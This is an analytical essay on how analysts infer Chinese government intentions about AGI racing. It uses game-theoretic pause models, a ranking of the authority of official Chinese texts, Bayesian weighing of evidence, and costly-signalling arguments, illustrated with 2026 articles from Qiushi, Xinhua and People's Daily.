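# Inferring China's intentions on advanced AI from limited and strategic sources

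## What would it mean for China to race regardless?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Many American officials and executives describe the two countries as racing to get there first. Much of US policy, including the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips, rests on a belief about what the Chinese government intends. Because that government deliberates in private, foreign analysts infer its intentions from speeches, plans, company statements and spending, and they disagree sharply.

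The disagreement matters because of an argument that the journalist Derek Thompson often hears in conversations about AI safety. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) summarizes it this way: America must slow down AI development before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. Thompson adds that many people who defend US strategy to him this way begin by saying they are not China experts.

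A version of this argument appeared in the US debate in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The last of his three steps was coordination with authoritarian governments, which he said democratic governments should attempt "to the extent this is possible". Soon afterwards, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) reports both remarks, citing Reuters, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

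The claim that China will not slow down can be read as a forecast that China will keep advancing quickly while America does the same, or as a counterfactual claim that China would keep going even if America slowed. Only the counterfactual supports the conclusion that America should keep racing. The forecast could come true just because America keeps racing, and a planner in Washington who relied on it would be citing China's reaction to US policy as a reason for that policy.

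In an essay on AI arms races written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz contrasts two views of China's intentions. Advocates of a race commonly say that China would race anyway, while most critics hold that China is not aiming for AGI in the absence of an American attempt, so a US crash programme might create the rival it was meant to beat. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended such a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely then pointed out that the commission cited no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government intends to develop AGI for a decisive advantage.

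If China and America are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. China would then race regardless of whether America slowed down, and would use any American slowdown to get ahead. But it might still sign an agreement that bound both sides and that each could check. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the dilemma is real, although he doubts that superintelligence would give its first owner the "decisive strategic advantage" that people in national-security circles expect.

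The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a game of this kind. Both countries benefit from a mutual pause, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. They can sustain the pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Even then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because if each side expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping alone. So evidence that China would exploit unilateral American restraint is not evidence that it would reject a verified deal.

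### Capability, aspiration and intention

A country's chips, data centres, engineers and money determine what it could do, but they don't show what its government intends to do. Thompson notes that China is significantly behind the United States in computing power and data centre construction, which is equally consistent with a government that is content to follow and one that wants to lead but cannot yet. Similarly, an excellent Chinese model proves that somebody in China could build it, but not that anyone in power has decided to reach AGI first.

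The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro thinks that scholars of China's rise use the word "intentions" too loosely. *Problems with Revisionism*, an article from APARC, the Stanford research centre where she was a fellow, explains five propositions she uses to try to make the term more precise. She begins by saying that intentions "consist of purposefully designing or manipulating means to achieve some end", which distinguishes them from aspirations, motives, preferences and goals. By that standard, a speech expressing hope that China will lead the world in AI is evidence of an aspiration. It becomes evidence of an intention once officials assign money, chips and people to the task.

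Mastro also separates what a state wants to bring about (outcome intentions) from how it prefers to get there (process intentions). In China's approach to international institutions, she finds that Beijing wants to change the outcomes without overturning the process. In AI, leadership is an outcome, and racing is one process for reaching it. Racing here means putting resources and speed into being first to AGI, even if other goals suffer. A government could instead seek leadership through factories, robots and cheap models, so Beijing's wanting to lead in AI doesn't by itself show that it is racing to AGI.

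Her next proposition is that analysts should ask whom an intention harms or benefits instead of labeling it "good" or "bad". Chinese control of more of the South China Sea would damage US interests even if China never used force to get it. A China with no interest in AGI could also damage US interests by using AI well in its army or its export industries. She then argues that intentions vary within an issue as well as between issues, so a government might race in robotics, follow in language models and have no settled view on superintelligence.

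Mastro's last proposition is the most relevant to the slow-down argument. She holds that outsiders can know a state's current intentions to a great degree, in contrast to scholars who think they can hardly know its intentions at all. Future intentions are less knowable because states have yet to form them. How Beijing would respond to an American slowdown is largely a question about future intentions. There may be no plan for an analyst to discover, because nobody in Beijing has had to make one.

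### Who "China" is

China is not a single actor, though the discussion so far has treated it as one for convenience. The top leadership around Xi Jinping sets priorities and would have to approve any agreement with Washington. According to Sheehan, Xi sees AI as an enabler of a huge number of industries. Sheehan says China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology but, unlike many Americans, do not read every new development as a sign that AGI is approaching.

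Below that level, interest in AGI is more open. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology, and reports that Beijing and several provinces began writing AGI into local initiatives that year. Companies are more outspoken still. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, which Thompson cites, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng comes across as devoted to building AGI.

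Which of these actors matters depends on the question. Companies with enough chips and talent could start a race without any decision by the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body. But whether China would slow down in return for American restraint depends on the leadership, since only it could make that bargain and force the companies to keep it. Liang's ambitions are good evidence of how fast DeepSeek will try to go, but weak evidence of what Xi would agree to.

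### Four hypotheses

Analysts' views of China's aims fall roughly into four groups. In one, China is an *unconditional racer* that would try to be first to AGI whatever the United States did. The Jamestown Foundation comes close to this view when it calls the pursuit of AGI a top-priority project within the Party's technology planning. So does CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, which holds that the two countries are in a race to build AGI and that China's companies, institutes and national government share the goal. Both describe a China that is racing now, but evidence of its effort alone cannot show that it would race whatever the United States did, because the United States has been racing the whole time.

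A *conditional racer* speeds up because the United States does and would slow down in return for credible US restraint. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

A *fast follower* aims to stay close behind the leader and copy what works. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves this way. He said they think American companies are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that Chinese companies can use the results. This doesn't necessarily mean Chinese firms are indifferent to AGI, which Chorzempa thinks they take more seriously than most people believe.

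An *application-first developer* mainly wants AI used throughout its economy and does not organise policy around AGI. Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. AEI (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case, starting from a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University put to a panel. Krejsa asked why AI had not already destabilised US-China relations more, since Xi ought to find even a slender US lead nearly intolerable if he believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy. One possible answer is that Xi does not believe them, and another is that he does but has few good options.

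The hypotheses come apart when one asks what China would do under different American policies.

| | US speeds up | US holds steady | US slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional racer** | Full effort | Full effort | Full effort, with a chance to overtake |
| **Conditional racer** | Speeds up | Holds its pace | Slows, if it can trust the restraint |
| **Fast follower** | Speeds up to stay close | Keeps its distance | Slows, with less to copy; seeks no agreement |
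| **Application-first developer** | Adopts the better models; little else changes | Carries on | Carries on |

Only the last column clearly separates the unconditional racer from the other hypotheses, and it describes a policy that Washington has not tried. In the first column, China works hard on advanced AI under three of the four hypotheses, so Chinese effort during an American sprint does little to show which hypothesis is correct.

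If China is a fast follower, both sides of the American debate could be wrong. China might slow down when the leader does, contrary to the claim that it will not. But it would not need a treaty or want inspectors, so diplomats would be wrong to take its slower pace as a willingness to negotiate.

Gan's model shows why a follower would slow. The follower's progress has two sources, its own research and the diffusion of knowledge from the leader:

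progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about a tenth in Gan's calibration. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the second term shrinks with it. A follower that starts six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. Gan's parameters imply that its monthly progress has by then fallen to less than half its initial rate. The numbers are illustrative. Gan calibrates them to targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured them for China.

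But Gan's follower runs at full speed throughout, and its progress still drops. If China depends on American ideas to a similar degree, it would appear to slow after an American pause even if it were racing unconditionally. To tell the hypotheses apart, an analyst would have to look at the chips, money and people going into Chinese frontier research, not at how quickly Chinese models improve.

The phrase "if the United States slows" raises a further difficulty, because Beijing would not see every American slowdown as restraint. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown could win time for safety work without giving up America's lead. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes see both the proposal and the official resistance to it as ways of containing China. Global Times has its own reasons to print that reading, but the logic does not depend on them. A conditional racer reacting more to American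 efforts to stay ahead than to the pace of American model development would have little reason to slow if America trained models more cautiously but kept restricting chips.

Whether a country is a conditional racer can also change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose whether to sprint for superintelligence. When both are confident that superintelligence is possible and neither gives much weight to the harm from a catastrophe, the laggard becomes desperate and races. A mutual pause is rational in more cases when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can win. The same government could therefore belong in different rows of the table depending on what it believed about the technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more hopefully that cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations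 come to understand that a race endangers even its winner. That argument is about what a well-informed government ought to want, and whether China's leaders see the risks that way is a separate, empirical question.

The real China may well be a blend. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS looked at the country through four lenses of its own and judged China's approach to AGI to be a messy, still-developing mix of them. It found that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. How much the slow-down argument is worth depends on the proportions of the blend.

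### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

Most documents about Chinese AI fit more than one of the hypotheses. The usual tool for weighing such evidence is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that China is racing, and then an official text calls on the country to lead the world in AI. The reader thinks a racing government would publish such a text with probability 0.8, and a government that was not racing with probability 0.6, since ambitious industrial policy tends to sound like that. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so the odds go from 1:1 to 1.33:1 and the probability of racing rises from 50% to 57%.

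Suppose an order moving scarce chips from industrial users to a single AGI project has a probability of 0.6 if the government is racing and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio is 6, so the order raises the probability of racing from 50% to 86%. A racing government is less likely to produce the order than the speech, but the order is much better evidence because a government that was not racing would rarely issue it. Readers go wrong when they ask only whether a racing government would produce a text.

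With four hypotheses, the likelihood ratio can differ for each pair. Suppose a reader gives each hypothesis a 25% chance, then sees a leader's speech naming AGI as a national goal. Say the probability of such a speech is 0.8 if China is an unconditional or a conditional racer, 0.5 if it is a fast follower, and 0.2 if it is an application-first developer. The combined probability of the two racing hypotheses rises from 50% to about 70%. But the ratio between those two is exactly 1, so the speech doesn't help the reader judge whether China, if it is racing, would do so regardless.

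Diplomacy can be just as uninformative. When Donald Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, the two governments launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left their technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). CBS News (2026) described the result as an agreement to set up an AI safety channel. A conditional racer would want such a channel as a route to mutual restraint. An unconditional racer might also want it, hoping that talks would slow the Americans down. A fast follower or an application-first developer would lose little by joining, so the launch barely favours any of the four explanations.

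Weak evidence can add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Five separate texts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would together raise a reader's estimate from 50% to about 81%. If five officials were repeating one speech by Xi, their statements would count as one piece of evidence, and the estimate should stay at 57%.

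## How do analysts judge the authority of a Chinese official text?

An analyst must know who was repeating whom, and whether the original speaker had the standing to set policy, before counting five officials' statements as one piece of evidence. Chinese state media publish a great deal about AI, but most of it does not commit anyone in power to anything. Analysts therefore start by sorting texts by authority. Authoritative texts express the position of the Party or state leadership, while the leadership merely permits many others.

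In *Valedictory*, Alice Miller, who once analysed China for the CIA, traces the method to the study of Nazi propaganda during the Second World War and, later, of the Soviet press. Miller takes its premises from the political scientist Alexander George. He assumed that the rulers use the media as an instrument of policy, coordinate what appears to serve their goals, and control the content centrally. If that is right, an analyst can infer the purposes of the people who approved a text from what was published and where.

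Miller adds that China has long had two kinds of publication. Internal ones have a restricted readership and let officials and experts argue over options before a decision, while public ones announce and explain the decision afterwards. Foreigners mostly read the public ones, so they can identify a settled position more easily than they can follow an ongoing debate.

### The ladder of authority

Miller divides Chinese sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), her scheme became known through a footnote in a paper by Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment. The documents that matter for AI rank roughly as follows under her scheme, from most to least authoritative:

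| Text | Whose position it states |
|---|---|
| Party congress report | The Party's collective line, usually for five years |
| Politburo readout, or a speech by Xi | The top leadership |
| State Council opinion | The central government, instructing ministries and provinces |
| Ministry notice, or an article signed by a minister | One ministry, working within the leadership's line |
| Article in a Party journal | Anyone from Xi to an academic, depending on the byline |
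| Pen-name commentary | The office behind the name |
| State think-tank report | The institute, and perhaps the agency it serves |
| Article or interview by a scholar | The scholar |

Analysts can rank official texts only approximately, because speeches, government documents and newspaper commentary each have their own ranking. Xi's speeches outrank those of other Politburo members, which outrank those of ministers. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one from the Foreign Ministry, which outranks a spokesman's answer at a press briefing. In People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, editorials and the slightly lower-ranking "commentator articles" represent the Central Committee's views, but most of the paper's other content does not.

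Pen names make a text's authority harder to judge. In June 2022 People's Daily carried a commentary under the pen name "Zhong Zuwen". China Media Project explains in *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) that the name is a disguised abbreviation of "article of the Organization Department", the body that manages officials' careers. Tsai and Kao collected the names of more than 20 writing teams that publish this way in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*. Party members recognise the office behind such a byline, but outsiders tend to take it for a journalist's name.

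Specialists disagree about how much weight commentary published under pen names deserves. Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, call it authoritative and think it conveys the Party's views accurately. Swaine is more cautious and, according to *Deciphering China's Intentions* (2020), classes the pen-name editorials of People's Daily as quasi-authoritative. Part of the disagreement is about what "official" means, since an article can accurately convey the Organization Department's view without reflecting a Politburo decision.

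Scholars and most think-tank researchers rank near the bottom in authority, though foreign readers often quote them. Miller explains that Chinese experts advance their careers by pitching ideas to the leadership, much as their counterparts in Washington do. An opinion piece may carry no political weight until a leader takes it up. Commercial publications are also easy to misread. Miller's main example is Global Times, which belongs to the publishers of People's Daily but needs to sell copies. Its editors must stay within the Party's limits, but a strident article may still reflect its readers' tastes more than Xi's views.

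### The reading method

Analysts first use the most authoritative texts to establish the "line", the leadership's settled position on a subject. They then look for deviations from it in other texts. According to Miller, a deviation may mean that the emphasis of policy has changed, that a new line is coming, or that somebody disagrees. Choosing between these explanations takes what she calls "large files and long memories", and she warns that the work is closer to literary criticism than to a mechanical procedure.

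Analysts look first at the byline and the placement. Zhong Zuwen's commentary, for example, appeared on page 2 of People's Daily, after prominent front-page coverage of new regulations, so it explained a decision the leadership had already made. Analysts also check whether the text is an original. When Chinese media publish a leader's speech, officials have vetted the wording, but they have not vetted a foreign newspaper's report of it. A state-media commentary on the speech contains only what the commentator chose to stress.

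Analysts also need to consider a text's intended readers. In January 2026 People's Daily printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?", a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A month later the English-language China Daily ran excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026). It added "Better slow than sorry" to the headline and included a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own. Someone who saw only the English version might mistake one scientist's opinion, under a headline written for foreigners, for an official call to slow down.

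A hawk could just as easily find a professor to quote. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Cao (2026), in *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* ("As AI starts to cross the line"), that failing to develop is itself the greatest insecurity in the age of AI. Xiao's remark has the same level of authority as Zeng's, and neither establishes what the leadership thinks.

Analysts then look for changes in set formulas. Miller's example is the "four modernizations", a list of goals that Premier Zhou Enlai announced in 1964. For years Chinese media listed them in the same order: agriculture, industry, science and technology, national defence. In February 1981 they began putting industry first, and kept doing so. Nobody explained the change, but its consistency showed that it had been ordered. To notice it, a reader had to compare articles from before and after the change.

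Analysts also consider who repeats a phrase. In *Lost in Translation*, Garcia (2026) examines a report that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published on 13 May 2026, the day Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit. The institute is a research arm of the Ministry of State Security and writes mainly for the Party commission that directs foreign policy. Its report described the rivalry with America as a "strategic stalemate", Mao's 1938 term for the middle phase of a long war. Garcia treats the report as close to an official assessment because of whom the institute serves.

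But neither the Foreign Ministry nor Xi repeated the phrase in public over the following weeks. Garcia takes their silence as a sign that the phrase came from the security apparatus rather than the diplomats. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because Garcia could also have taken repetition as support, by treating it as evidence that the phrase was important. The silence should at least lower an analyst's confidence that "strategic stalemate" is the leadership's own line.

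Finally, analysts check whether ministries act on the text. Many slogans from speeches never appear in a ministry notice that sets a deadline and names the office responsible. When one does, officials lower down have been told to treat it as an instruction.

### Qing Yuan's article in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, published an article by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI could develop goals that diverge from what humans expect and might even pose grave risks to human survival.

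That sentence ends a paragraph about dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan concludes from all of these that no country can manage the risks alone. In this context, the sentence is weaker evidence that Beijing has adopted the outlook of the AI safety movement than it might suggest when read alone.

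To explain why countries are failing to cooperate, the article blames "individual countries", clearly including the United States, for repeated unilateral export controls that split the global AI supply chain. Qing Yuan argues that this destroys the trust needed for joint work on military AI and risk assessment. The article proposes starting with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and AI applications that improve ordinary people's lives.

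None of those subjects has much to do with AI escaping control. Qing Yuan calls for innovation and risk control to advance together, with room for industry to experiment and safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but not for slower development. Qing Yuan also asks other countries to change their export policies but offers nothing on China's own pace of development in return.

It is unclear whether "Qing Yuan" is a writing team's pen name or a single author. *Qiushi* gives no affiliation, and the name does not identify an office as "Zhong Zuwen" does. Publication in *Qiushi* doesn't establish the author's rank, because the journal prints speeches by Xi as well as articles by people far below him. The safest description is that the editors of a leading Party journal approved the article and that its author's rank is unknown.

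The intended readers are easier to identify. *Qiushi* is a Chinese-language journal that Party officials read, so Qing Yuan was probably not writing only to impress foreigners. But the article is about diplomacy and appeared less than two months after the two governments launched their AI dialogue, so it may have been meant to show Chinese officials how to argue China's case abroad.

Much of Qing Yuan's safety language is borrowed. Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which *Qiushi*'s website had published in July, uses the same words to call for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control. The two texts also share a sentence opposing countries that put their own security above that of others. Qing Yuan closes by describing AI as a fine steed to be ridden well. That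 image comes from Xi, who wants the horse to run both fast and steadily, according to Nanfang Daily's *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径* (2026) ("Accurately grasping AI's logic of development and path of governance").

In July, Zhong presented loss of control as a matter of opinion, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance alongside Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. Zhong concluded that more and more people considered the risk real. In November, Qing Yuan's sentence about human survival stated the danger directly, without attributing it to anyone.

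Zhong, however, had come closer to requesting restraint than Qing Yuan's article did, by urging the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently. Other official outlets were also more guarded. On 28 October, an author from a state think tank wrote in Xinhua Net's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning as AI crosses the line") that recent incidents did not yet prove a general loss of control.

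On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website repeated Qing Yuan's warning word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). Less than a minute later it posted the proposals separately as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a just and reasonable global AI governance system"). Neither extract includes the passage on export controls, but both link back to the original. The repetition shows that the editors still approved of the warning eleven days later and wanted more people to see it. But the two people credited with planning the extracts had also edited Zhong's article in July, so this was one newsroom promoting its own material, which adds little to the evidence that anyone above the editors agreed.

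### Comparison with Xi and Chen Yixin

Two higher-ranking texts indicate how far Qing Yuan had moved from the official line. Xi gave a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI keep improving human welfare and advancing civilisation"), a Xinhua commentary, summarised it the same day. Xi called for open innovation, awareness of risk, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance. He said that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo.

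In the Xinhua summary, safety comes second, after a call to seize a historic opportunity and spread AI through every industry. The commentator says that AI must be safe and controllable, but mentions neither an intelligence explosion nor a threat to human survival. Because a summary can leave things out, it is weaker evidence than the speech itself. Still, a commentator explaining Xi's priorities would have had strong reason to include a warning of extinction if Xi had wanted to make it a theme.

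Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on AI on 13 September through an outlet of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The essay follows the conventions of official discourse and reuses phrases from Xi's July speech, according to *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) in the French review Le Grand Continent. Because Chen signed it as a serving minister, it clearly carries more authority than an article by an unidentified author.

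Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). His main concern is that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, and his second is cyberattacks that expose sensitive data. But his ministry handles these subjects, so a security minister might well write the same essay whether or not he privately worried about superintelligence. His silence about extinction is therefore only weak evidence that the leadership dismisses the risk.

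So the most alarming claim comes from the author with the least established authority. It is also the most recent, which allows two readings.

A sceptic would say that Qing Yuan was using a vivid danger to support a familiar argument for global governance on China's terms. That would fit Matt Sheehan's view that China's leaders do not see each advance as a sign that AGI is near. On this reading, the leadership's beliefs about existential risk have not changed.

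The opposing case starts from Miller's premise of control. Editors of the Central Committee's journal are unlikely to print, and then reprint, a claim that AI might threaten human survival by accident. New positions can also appear in commentary before leaders adopt them, so it proves little that Xi's speech four months earlier lacked similar language. This case would be much stronger if the byline turned out to belong to a central Party office.

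The disagreement is largely about how much freedom *Qiushi* gives its contributors, and some illustrative numbers show why that matters. Suppose a leadership that took extinction seriously would order such a sentence with probability 0.3, and one that did not would order it with probability 0.05. Suppose also that, under either leadership, there is an independent 0.4 chance that a contributor would write the sentence unprompted and the editors would accept it. The probability of seeing the sentence is then:

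worried leadership: 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58

unworried leadership: 1 − (0.95 × 0.6) = 0.43

The likelihood ratio is 0.58/0.43, or about 1.35, which raises the analyst's estimate from 50% to 57%. If the analyst learned that the leadership had ordered the same sentence, the ratio would be 0.3/0.05, or 6, and the estimate would rise to 86% instead.

The warning would gain authority if it appeared in a Politburo readout or a People's Daily editorial, and still more if ministries required Chinese laboratories to test for loss of control before releasing a model. On 5 December the article was less than three weeks old, so it was too early to conclude much from the absence of a new rule.

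### Authority is not sincerity

Placing a text correctly on the ladder of authority tells an analyst whose position it states, but not whether that person believes it. George's premise was that rulers use the media as an instrument, and a speech by Xi is an instrument too. Xi's rank makes his line about a symphony official, but he could have said it because he wants shared control of a dangerous technology, or just as easily because he mainly wants Washington to lift its chip controls.

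Authoritative texts are often vague. Xi's wish for the horse to run both fast and steadily could be quoted by a ministry that wanted to hurry AI into factories or by a regulator that wanted stricter testing, and both would be following the official line. The formula shows that Xi wants speed and safety, but not which he would give up if he had to choose. Analysts would need to know that to judge whether his government is racing.

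Lower-ranking authors sometimes write more plainly because their words don't commit anyone else. Zeng and Xiao each took a clearer position than the Xinhua commentator who explained Xi's speech. Analysts therefore often have to choose between a candid text that commits only its author and an authoritative one that officials drafted to keep the leadership's options open.

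## When do official words predict what Beijing does?

A government that wants Washington to lift its chip controls has a reason to sound cautious about AI whether or not it is. American officials know this, so they discount what Beijing tells them. Political scientists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whatever the speaker intends. They contrast it with a *costly signal*, an act that a government with the opposite intention would lose too much by imitating.

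### The arithmetic of a signal

A signal shows whether a government is sincere only if a sincere government would gain more from being believed than it would lose by sending the signal, and an insincere one would lose more than it would gain. Suppose Beijing would gain 10 units if Washington believed it was holding back on AGI, and it could signal restraint by, for example, admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres. A restrained government would lose 4 units by doing so, mostly in secrecy, and come out 6 ahead. A racing government would lose 15, because it would have to stop the work that inspectors might find, and end up 5 behind. Only the restrained government would admit inspectors, so Washington could believe it.

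A published safety pledge doesn't distinguish a restrained government from one racing to build advanced AI, because both would publish one. The racing government might risk more, since someone could later embarrass it by exposing the racing, but that risk would be too small to deter it.

| Act | Net gain if restrained | Net gain if racing | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pledge (costs 1 and 2) | 9 | 8 | Both |
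| Separating signal (costs 4 and 15) | 6 | −5 | Only the restrained government |
| Very expensive act (costs 12 and 20) | −2 | −10 | Neither |

The bottom row shows that even a sincere government would refuse some acts, because it would lose more by them than it would gain from being believed. A missing signal therefore proves little. A larger benefit can also make a signal worth faking. If being believed were worth 20 instead of 10, a racing government would accept the loss of 15 and still gain 5. So the more Washington offers in return for proof of restraint, the larger the loss that proof must impose on a racing government.

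Xi made a pledge that was easy to make in 2015, when he said that China would not militarise the Spratlys, a group of islands in the South China Sea. Satellite images soon showed that China was doing so, according to *Deciphering China’s Intentions*.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. A safety pledge would tie Xi's hands only if somebody in China could punish him for abandoning it. A pledge by a Chinese company would be even weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions because, as CSET points out, the companies that lead much of the work on AI may have different motives from their governments.

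Authoritarian leaders can tie their hands in less obvious ways. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) examines one of them, anti-foreign demonstrations. Letting a crowd gather is dangerous for a government that may later have to disperse it, so foreigners can learn things from its decision to allow or stop a protest that they can't learn from a press release.

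Even cheap talk can change what a rival believes. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a crisis in which a threatened state can build arms, find allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. Words that make a government look hostile may therefore provoke a reaction that hurts it, and a government with modest aims has less reason to take that risk.

The same reasoning suggests that analysts should usually give ambitious statements about AI more weight than reassuring ones. A Chinese official who promises to overtake America makes tighter chip controls more likely, a risk that promises of caution don't carry. But officials also boast to please their superiors, and a government that was racing might tell them to stop boasting.

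### Texts written for officials

Many official texts are addressed only to readers inside China. In The Scholar's Stage's *The World That China Wants (Part I)*, the blogger Tanner Greer argues that Party leaders state their long-term goals openly to guide the cadres who have to carry them out. If he is right, leaders who lied in such a text to deceive Washington would also misdirect their own country. For example, if they announced that they wanted AI in factories but really wanted a rush to AGI, provincial officials would build industrial parks and banks would lend to robot makers.

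The more people who have to act on an official text, the more a misleading one would disrupt Beijing's own plans. Spreading AI through an economy takes millions of people, and the leadership can hardly instruct them all in secret. A crash programme to build AGI might need only a few companies and several thousand engineers, whom officials could brief privately. Published plans for the wide use of AI are therefore probably sincere, but the absence of AGI from such plans is much weaker evidence that nobody is pursuing it.

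Propaganda may also lose its persuasive power when the government has to contradict its earlier arguments. *Twisted Tongue* proposes this effect, drawing on a survey experiment from December 2022, when China was abandoning its strict COVID policy. A leadership that expects to change course therefore has a reason not to commit itself too plainly.

Vague wording lets leaders change course more easily without contradicting themselves. The best-known example is the 24-character formula that Deng Xiaoping issued in the early 1990s. Foreign readers often quote four of its characters, which roughly mean "hide our capabilities and bide our time", sometimes as proof of a concealed plan to dominate. But the next four say that China should still "do something". *Deciphering China's Intentions* concludes that Deng phrased the message to give future leaders as much flexibility as possible, and that it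 reveals little about China's intentions.

Xi's 2017 goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century has the same weakness. It could mean modern weapons, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or a military that operates worldwide. Senior officials may not have decided which, and may be leaving the details to the armed forces. Hawks who read the vagueness as concealment therefore have to rule out the possibility that officials haven't yet decided what the goal means.

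### What People's Daily can predict

Chan and Zhong (*Reading China*, 2018) tested how well official media predict policy by building a Policy Change Index from about 1.9 million People's Daily articles, covering nearly every issue since 1946. They reasoned that editors put the leadership's priorities on the front page, so a sudden change in the kind of article that appears there may mean a change of policy is coming.

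For each quarter, they trained a neural network on the previous five years of articles to predict which ones had appeared on the front page. They then checked its accuracy on articles from those same years that they had held back, and on articles from the new quarter. They scored accuracy with F1, which rewards a model both for finding the front-page articles and for not mislabelling others:

index = |F1 on held-back articles − F1 on the new quarter|

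If the score fell from 0.70 to 0.55, for example, the index would be 0.15. A rise in the score also raises the index. In early 1993 the network did unusually well on the new quarter. Reformers and conservatives had pulled the paper in different directions for years, but now its priorities consistently matched the reformers'.

The index rose sharply before the Great Leap Forward in 1958, Deng's reforms in 1978, the faster market reforms of 1993 and the slowdown in reform after 2004. It reportedly had no major false alarms. But the index gave no warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao began as a covert operation against his opponents, or of the 2008 stimulus, which was a response to the global financial crisis. It also missed the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989 and the three-year pause in reform that followed, because the government did not want to discuss them.

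These results are less impressive as forecasts than they look. Chan and Zhong compared the index with events that historians had already picked out, and the lead times varied widely. The 1993 jump preceded the reform programme by less than a year, but the one in early 2004 came more than 18 months before the government launched the slogan they match it to. They also acknowledge that the network's word representations drew on People's Daily text from as late as 2017, so its "predictions" about earlier decades used some later information.

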